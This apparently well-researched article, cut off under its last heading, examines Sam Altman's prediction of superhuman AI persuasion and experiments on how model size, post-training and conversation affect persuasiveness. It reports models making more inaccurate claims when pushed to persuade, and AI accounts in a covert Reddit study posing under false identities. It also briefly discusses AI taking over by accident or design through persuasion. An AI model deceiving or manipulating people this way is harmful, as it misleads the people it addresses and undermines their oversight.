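# Sam Altman's "superhuman persuasion" prediction and the evidence on how AI persuasiveness scales

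## What did Altman predict, and what would count as superhuman persuasion?

AI persuasion means using artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. In recent years the AI has nearly always been a large language model, a program that learns to write and converse from huge amounts of text, like the models behind ChatGPT. Campaigns, advertisers, swindlers and governments have uses for cheap persuasion, so most discussion treats it as a risk, above all to elections. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) adds a more dramatic worry about human control of AI: a system that cannot yet act in the world by itself might talk people into acting for it.

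The best-known forecast about AI persuasion comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He wrote on X that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". He posted this at 12:19 a.m. UTC on 25 October 2023, when it was still 24 October in California.

Altman made three claims in that sentence: AI will surpass humans at persuasion, it will do so well before it surpasses them at general intelligence (the whole range of intellectual work), and the results may be very strange. The second claim is the most informative, because anyone who expects AI to surpass people at everything already accepts the first. Altman did not give a date for either milestone or say how long "well before" is. He also did not say which humans AI would surpass, or why persuasion should be easier for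 a machine than the rest of intelligence. A week later, Lee (2023) noted in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* that Altman had not elaborated on the strange outcomes either.

### What Altman said before and after

His earlier testimony to the US Senate comes closest to explaining how AI could become so persuasive. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley described a paper in which a language model predicted people's survey answers from the media they consumed, and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman called this one of his "areas of greatest concern", along with the models' more general ability "to manipulate, to persuade" and to supply one-on-one interactive disinformation, with a presidential election due the next year. He stressed that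 the models interact with people and can predict them well. He also expected people to adapt. He said photoshopped images fooled the public for a while, until people learned that images might be fake, and that AI would be "like that, but on steroids". He wanted companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The broadcaster VOA reported that when senators asked which models should need a licence, he suggested the ability to persuade or manipulate a person's beliefs as a "great threshold".

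Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, thought it worse that AI systems might manipulate people "maybe not even intentionally". By 2025 Altman shared this worry. In an on-stage conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October, published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he sorted most thinking about AI safety into two camps, one afraid of bad people using AI and the other of a misaligned AI that takes over on purpose. He found it "much scarier and more interesting" that models might take over by accident. He said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it may subtly convince everyone of something without any intention. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade", and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

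This worry differs from the one in the post. A model could accidentally persuade people by pulling enough of them slightly in one direction for long enough, without having to out-argue a good human in any single conversation. Altman told Cowen that about a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and that users had consistently named it their most trusted product from a big technology company.

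### Better than whom, and at what?

The people Lee interviewed in 2023 disagreed about whether the prediction had already come true, and they had no agreed measure of superhuman persuasion to settle the question. Phil Siegel, who runs a centre for threat simulation, said that some AI was "already at that point". Aiden Buzzetti, the president of a conservative advocacy group, saw nothing superhuman in a persuasive AI and compared it to "a human who is rhetorically gifted".

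Whether an AI's persuasion counts as superhuman depends partly on which humans it is compared with. The average person has had little practice at changing minds and knows few facts about, say, pension reform, so being more persuasive than that person is a modest achievement. A professional canvasser or a champion debater is harder to beat, and the most persuasive person alive is harder still. "Superhuman" could refer to any of these comparisons, and an AI might surpass the average person years before it surpasses the most persuasive one.

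The setting matters as much. A static message is a single text that the reader cannot answer. In a conversation, the persuader can find out what a person believes and respond to it, and Altman's testimony focused on this danger. The 2024 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues used static messages and found that larger models persuade only slightly better than much smaller ones. The 2026 contests used text conversations, and Tadepalli reports that AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in them. Influence on a whole society also depends on who pays attention, whom they trust, what the other side is doing, and throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time. A model could be superhuman in throughput even if its arguments were ordinary.

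Persuasion also differs from manipulation, though Altman mentioned them together in the Senate. Persuasion is any change of mind that a communicator brings about. Manipulation is persuasion by deceit, by exploiting fear or loneliness, or by hiding the persuader's aims, so that people cannot properly weigh what they hear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes the harmful kind as "strategic distortion of human behavior". But Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, whose remarks appear in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, accepts that even manipulation can be good, for instance when it gets people to eat better. Much persuasion is also benign. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, cite research from Cornell and MIT in which chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A chatbot that cites real evidence and one that invents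 it may shift opinion by the same amount, so measuring attitude change alone cannot distinguish them.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from randomised survey experiments. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for free city buses. They recruit 1,000 people and randomly split them into two groups of 500. One group talks with the chatbot about buses. The other, the control group, talks with it about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement with "city buses should be free" from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the bus group 55. Because the split was random, the groups should have been alike at the start, so the researchers can attribute the gap to the conversation about buses. The persuasive effect is 5 percentage points on average, which could mean that everyone moved by 5 points or that one person in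 ten moved by 50.

Luck alone can open up a gap between two groups. How large a gap depends on the number of people and on how widely their answers vary, which the standard deviation measures (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average). With a standard deviation of 25 points, the uncertainty in the gap, its standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2}{500}+\frac{25^2}{500}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points.}$$

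A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 1.9 to 8.1 points. If researchers ran the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval would shrink to between 4 and 6 points. Researchers sometimes divide the effect by the standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. Here, 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations.

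To test for *superhuman* persuasion, the researchers need another group, who talk about buses with a human. If this group averages 53, the chatbot's lead is 2 points. With 500 people per group, the interval for that lead runs from about −1 to 5, so the researchers cannot rule out that the chatbot and the human are equally persuasive. With 5,000 per group, it runs from 1 to 3, and they can conclude that the chatbot was more persuasive. A study that finds AI and humans "about equal" may therefore have been too small to detect a difference.

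The design has limits, because participants have agreed to pay attention and lose nothing by changing an answer on a scale. It also misses most of the accidental persuasion Altman described, since there is no control group left if nearly everybody talks to the same model for years.

### OpenAI's own yardstick

On 18 December 2023, less than two months after Altman's post, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. The framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its persuasion scale graded a model by the level of human persuasion it could produce at almost no cost, in static text or in conversation.

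| Risk level | What the model can do | What OpenAI's rules permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Release |
| Medium | Match a reputable newspaper's op-ed, or a conversation with a typical person | Release |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Neither |

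The rules applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added its safeguards. The company admitted that its thresholds were speculative. The scale goes from a typical person to someone who could swing a national election, with no level for the canvassers and debaters in between. OpenAI used the word "superhuman" only for the critical level, which it did not define by comparison with humans. A model could beat every professional canvasser by several points on a survey and still fall far short of that level.

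OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. The new version tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (for example, impossible with 2021 tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote, without going through the criteria one by one, that persuasion did not fit them and that many of its risks called for solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

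Experts disagreed about the change. One AI safety researcher, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since children or people under authoritarian rule may be in far more danger than others. An average effect would hide such differences. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought OpenAI was treating persuasion as a "mundane and reversible" problem and doubted that it would stay one.

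Severity looks like OpenAI's better argument. Researchers can measure a shift in attitudes fairly well, as the bus example shows. It is harder to link a shift of a few points on a survey to thousands of deaths, and OpenAI's old scale included no method for doing so. But other developers reached a different conclusion. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. OpenAI lists the risk again in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, though it calls its approach "exploratory", sets no thresholds and prefers to monitor models after release. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again after one of its models neared the critical level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

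### The opposing forecast

In the same month that OpenAI dropped persuasion, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predicted that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that chess, where machines far surpass people, is a poor guide to most tasks. In tasks such as persuasion and forecasting, they argue, the outcome is partly random, so even a perfect performer would make many errors, and skilled humans are already close to that limit. They also predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

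They consider the self-interest condition critical. In one set of tests they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking with an AI, and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. They think such tests reveal little about whether an AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous.

Altman's post contains no such condition, so both predictions could be right. AI might change survey answers more than any professional can, yet be no better than a practised con artist at getting people to hand over their savings. But the predictions do conflict if Altman meant what OpenAI's critical level describes, because that level also depends on getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction needs to be more precise. For example, they are unsure how much to allow for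 humans' limited patience. That leaves a large question open, because an AI that persuades better than humans because it never tires is still more persuasive.

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions on forecasting and persuasion among those "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". That judgment is premature for persuasion. The AI systems in the 2026 contests did get people to give more real money to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded that sort of small, voluntary cost a year earlier. A fair test would have to lead people into a loss they would regret, and few ethics boards would approve it.

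## Do larger models persuade more?

When Altman made his forecast, language models had been getting better partly by getting bigger. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models generally predict text better and perform better on many tasks, though on some tasks extra size helps little or even hurts. If persuasiveness keeps improving with size, anyone who can pay for a big enough model can get a more persuasive one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) measured how much more persuasive larger models are in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*.

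### The 2024 experiment

The researchers compared 24 models. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download. These came from five families and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models at the time, whose makers had not disclosed their sizes.

A newly trained model only continues text, so companies train it further to follow instructions. Because each company does this differently, comparing their finished models would mix up the effects of size and training. The researchers therefore took the unfinished versions of the 22 open models and trained each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They had tested this method in a pilot with 2,325 participants, where a Llama 2 model trained this way was not significantly more or less persuasive than Meta's finished version.

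Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of 10 positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or making people work to receive Medicaid, for a total of 720 messages. For comparison, the study included one message per issue that was written by human researchers and that an earlier study had found persuasive. The researchers recruited 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. About three quarters read one AI message, 5% read a human one and the rest read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy on a 0–100 scale.

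Messages from a model of average size for the sample moved readers 5.77 percentage points in the intended direction, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human ones.

### How much does size add?

The researchers found that the persuasive effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size. For two models with $N_1$ and $N_2$ parameters, the expected difference in effect is

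$$1.26 \times \ln\left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right) \text{ points.}$$

The gain in persuasion depends only on the ratio of the models' sizes. A model twice as large gains 1.26 × ln 2 ≈ 0.87 points, and one ten times as large gains 1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion therefore adds as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, or from 100 billion to 1 trillion. The paper's title calls this a log scaling law. The slope is fairly uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.3 points for the gain from a tenfold increase. It also varied by issue, and extra size helped more on veterans' healthcare, for example, than on affirmative action.

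The abstract describes the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. That is hard to reconcile with the fitted line, since 2.9 points is half the average effect. The description comes from direct comparisons, in which Claude 3 Opus did not significantly outperform Qwen1.5-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters. But the study assigned only about 350 readers to each of the 14 smallest models. If their answers varied as much as in the bus example, the comparisons could easily have missed a real gap of 2 or 3 points. Alternatively, the true curve may flatten for the largest models, in which case a straight line through all the models exaggerates how much they gain from size.

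### Is there a ceiling?

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but each further gain requires a larger increase in model size. By the fitted slope, another 10 points would take a model about 2,800 times as large. The researchers therefore needed a further argument to predict an "imminent ceiling", and they found it by asking why larger models persuade more.

The researchers measured the messages' length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also scored task completion, giving a message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. They used GPT-4 for this scoring after its scores matched human scores 96% of the time on a sample of 200 messages.

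Task completion was the only one of these features that reliably predicted persuasiveness. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 did not persuade at all, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus scored a perfect 3. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. This suggests that small models persuade less because they sometimes ramble, drift off topic or argue for the wrong side. Once a model no longer makes these mistakes, increasing its size can't make it more persuasive in this way.

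This is a plausible account of why very small models fail, but weak evidence about what larger ones will do. The researchers did not preregister the analysis (commit to it before collecting the data), which leaves more room for chance findings. They also could not assign task completion at random. A model that stays on topic probably also knows more and argues better, so the score may partly reflect those unmeasured qualities. A bigger problem is that the scale stops at 3, so a dull but competent message scores as high as a brilliant one. Adjusting for this score mostly accounts for whether a model can write competently. It provides little evidence about the gains beyond basic competence that a superhuman persuader would need.

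The researchers also had to guess the sizes of the two commercial models. They assumed 300 billion parameters, while unconfirmed reports put the figure at around 1.7 trillion. If the models were larger than assumed, the conclusion would still hold, because size would have added even less persuasiveness. A more serious limitation is that none of the models had been trained to persuade. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 points but accepted that it could be higher for models with such training.

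The version published in the journal PNAS in March 2025 is more cautious. Its title drops the "log scaling law" and is now *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. It now describes task completion as a "potential mediator", meaning that model size may affect persuasion through task completion. It also says further scaling "may not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages, where the preprint said it "will not".

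But this version also adds a second argument for a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted several other curves to the data, and a log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, did slightly better than the rest on the standard measures of fit. When they left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for a power law, which keeps rising. Extended to a model of 3 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of the largest ones tested, the log-logistic curve predicts a gain of less than 1 point. At 30 trillion, it predicts 1.25 points. The power law would predict up to 5. Curves that fit the existing models about equally well therefore make very different predictions about future ones. The ceiling has better support than it had in 2024, but this analysis was exploratory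 too.

### Newer is not the same as larger

In April 2024, two months before the preprint, Anthropic published a study that seemed to show the opposite. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* compared five of the company's own models, two compact and three frontier (its largest and most capable). Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it and rated it again. The 56 claims covered topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. In both classes, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more or less persuasive than the human writers, who were ordinary participants competing for a bonus. Anthropic concluded that "as models get larger and more capable, they become more persuasive".

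The study doesn't show whether size itself makes a model more persuasive or whether other improvements in capability do. A new generation may have more parameters, but it also has different training data and different post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic has not disclosed the models' sizes, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of size from the others. The sample was also much smaller, with 3,832 participants in total and only three ratings for each argument.

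The two results are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues held the open models' training constant to isolate the effect of size, and found that the effect faded as models grew. Anthropic compared models that differed in both size and training, as a company's successive releases usually do, and found that persuasiveness rose. Altman's forecast was about AI in general, so Anthropic's comparison is closer to what he predicted, even though Hackenburg's 2024 study was the better experiment.

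### Size against the alternatives

The largest study of what makes a model persuasive is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The model tried to persuade them in a text conversation that lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. The researchers measured scale by training compute, the number of calculations that go into a model's initial training. Compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text the model learns from.

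The table compares the gains they found, in percentage points. The last column gives the persuasive effect without the change.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute (predicted, for frontier models) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
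| Reward model choosing the replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |

Larger models were still more persuasive among open models that had all received the same conversational training, with a tenfold increase in compute adding 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable relationship. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o achieved 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), although those models used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much compute. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by more than the 3.19 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase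 in compute. They attribute this gap to post-training because the two versions are thought to be the same size. That is probably right, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They first trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this had no significant effect. They had more success using a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the most promising one. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that this raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. This increase is probably the source of the paper's headline figure that post-training increased persuasiveness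 by up to 51%.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that fine-tuning, a form of further training, can make tiny models that anyone can download as persuasive as the biggest commercial ones. This goes a little further than the experiment showed, because a reward model selected every reply the small model sent. The small model could run on a laptop, but the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations, could not. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model to imitate persuasive conversations, they got no reliable gain.

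There is limited evidence that fine-tuning can make static messages more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained a Llama model of the same size on conspiracy texts to stop it from refusing. Training it further on the arguments from Anthropic's study increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. But they had only 835 participants across five groups, and they found that GPT-4 persuaded people no better than a neutral text, which conflicts with much larger experiments, so the fine-tuning result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

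Personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive, if at all. The *Science* team gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics, but no method added more than a point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result: GPT-4's tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than its generic ones.

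Conversation helped much more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* result matters for interpreting the 2024 experiment, because a capable model has few chances to show what it can do when readers cannot reply.

### More facts, less accuracy

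The most effective of the eight prompts that the *Science* team compared told the model to persuade with facts and evidence. This information prompt was 27% more persuasive than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the bare instruction, at least when an AI used them. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on listening and sharing experiences.

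Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains much of the difference between models too. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that prompts that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. These are correlations, since they didn't randomly assign the number of claims. A later experiment provides better evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI lost its lead over experts when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

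The extra claims were less reliable. Across the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker whose ratings tracked those of professionals judged 81% of claims to be more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% with other prompts and 62% with the information prompt. This version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt, personalisation and post-training would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Such a system would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

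The researchers doubt that the false claims are what persuade people. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pressed for more facts may run out of good ones. The team also told one large model to invent information, and it did not become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2024 study, the prompt that let models make up facts and sources was the most persuasive of the four. It therefore remains unclear whether lying makes models more persuasive.

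The information prompt does not make every model more persuasive either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using the same information prompt in its first experiment. The second experiment measured how much each model increased the share of people on its side of an issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased it by 20 percentage points with the information prompt and 17 with a plain request to persuade, while GPT-5 increased it by only 11 points with the information prompt and 20 with the plain request. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were much more persuasive. The study covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, so its results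 may not generalise as well as those from the study of 707 issues, but they cast doubt on whether piling up facts is the best strategy for every model.

### What remains of the 2024 result

Returns to size diminish in conversation as they do in static messages. In both, persuasiveness grew roughly with the logarithm of scale, so each further gain takes a larger increase in scale than the last. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness may increase more with scale in conversation than in static messages. The slopes alone do not show this, since the 2024 study of static messages found a gain of 2.9 points for ten times the parameters and the *Science* study of conversation found 1.59 for ten times the compute. But the 2024 sample included models that could barely write, and extra size helps such models most. For models beyond the 2024 frontier, the best-fitting curve in the PNAS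 version of that study predicts a gain of less than 1 point from a tenfold increase in size, which is smaller than the gain found in conversation.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that larger models persuade more only because they write more coherently, at least outside single messages. Both versions of GPT-4o could hold a coherent political argument, yet their persuasive effects differed by 3.5 points. This suggests that fluent models can still become more persuasive, and the cheapest improvements don't require more parameters. There may still be a limit to how much size alone can add to a 200-word message, but it would not constrain a company that changes its post-training with every release or a campaign that lets the model hold a conversation.

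## Does AI persuade better than people?

Experiments up to 2025 don't clearly show whether AI persuades better than people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven of them in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found that AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. But the results varied much more than chance would explain, and five of the 12 comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. An average over such different models is a poor guide to what the newest ones can do.

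In one of the seven, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, either with each other or with GPT-4. Half of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human when neither had those facts, but when GPT-4 had them, the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's side were 81% higher than against a human without them. The researchers first attributed this to personalisation. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they reported a calculation error and accepted that the experiment could not show that personalisation was responsible, because GPT-4 with the facts had not significantly outperformed GPT-4 without them.

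Another of the seven, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering them to an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was persuading them and 59.9% when a human was. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (10 points) than for right ones (3 points). It started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question, as people grew more resistant to Claude's wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall.

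OpenAI described its own test in the *o3 mini system card* of January 2025. The test used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Raters scored replies written by humans and by OpenAI's models, and the models' replies beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80–90% of the time. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above 95%. However, the raters judged how persuasive a reply looked, and they were not the people it was meant to persuade.

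### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to try to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and, according to The Decoder, earned 137 "deltas", which posters award to comments that have changed their view. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the main result as the AI being three to six times more persuasive than humans.

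Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned AI-generated comments. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that the topic's importance justified breaking the rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher but defended the value of the findings. The researchers then chose not to publish, according to Engadget, though a short preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), is in circulation.

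The false identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. A commenter posing as a rape survivor has an authority on some topics that an honest commenter lacks, so the result combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of the lie.

### The 2026 contests

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people who persuade for a living or compete at it, which none of the studies above did. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of 10 positions on British policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.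 The persuading AIs included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and they used the information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in their *Science* study.

The weakest human group was a representative sample of British crowd workers. The second was 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the 10 positions, picking those they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All groups except the crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's effect.

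The table gives each group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over it, in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Pay, besides prizes | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people (132) | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
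| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching (43) | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads use AI's average across three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, AI led them by 6.0 points, which is the figure to compare with the 4.1-point lead after coaching. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

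AI was more persuasive than people on all 10 issues. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each person. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, still 4 points below AI. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. To reduce the noise, the researchers pulled each person's estimate towards the group average, which would also make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. But without this adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates were nominally significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as AI. So probably no one in the study could match AI at this task, though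 someone outside it might.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

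### Why AI won

In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI whose replies were about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to arrive. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

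This is the study's best evidence about the cause, since the researchers assigned the limits at random. It also helps explain the earlier results. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, and without personal information it roughly tied with humans. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won partly through its confident language, such as "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 study, however, AI used fewer such words than the humans and still beat them.

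The researchers think greater volume persuades people by giving them more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the restricted AI much lower on argument strength and how much they learned, but only somewhat lower on making them feel understood.

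But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they made fewer than 5 per conversation. They were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12, so each of their claims was apparently more persuasive. And because the experiment restricted length and speed together, it cannot separate the effect of extra facts from the effect of a long, fast reply that leaves little time to think of objections.

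### Does winning by volume count?

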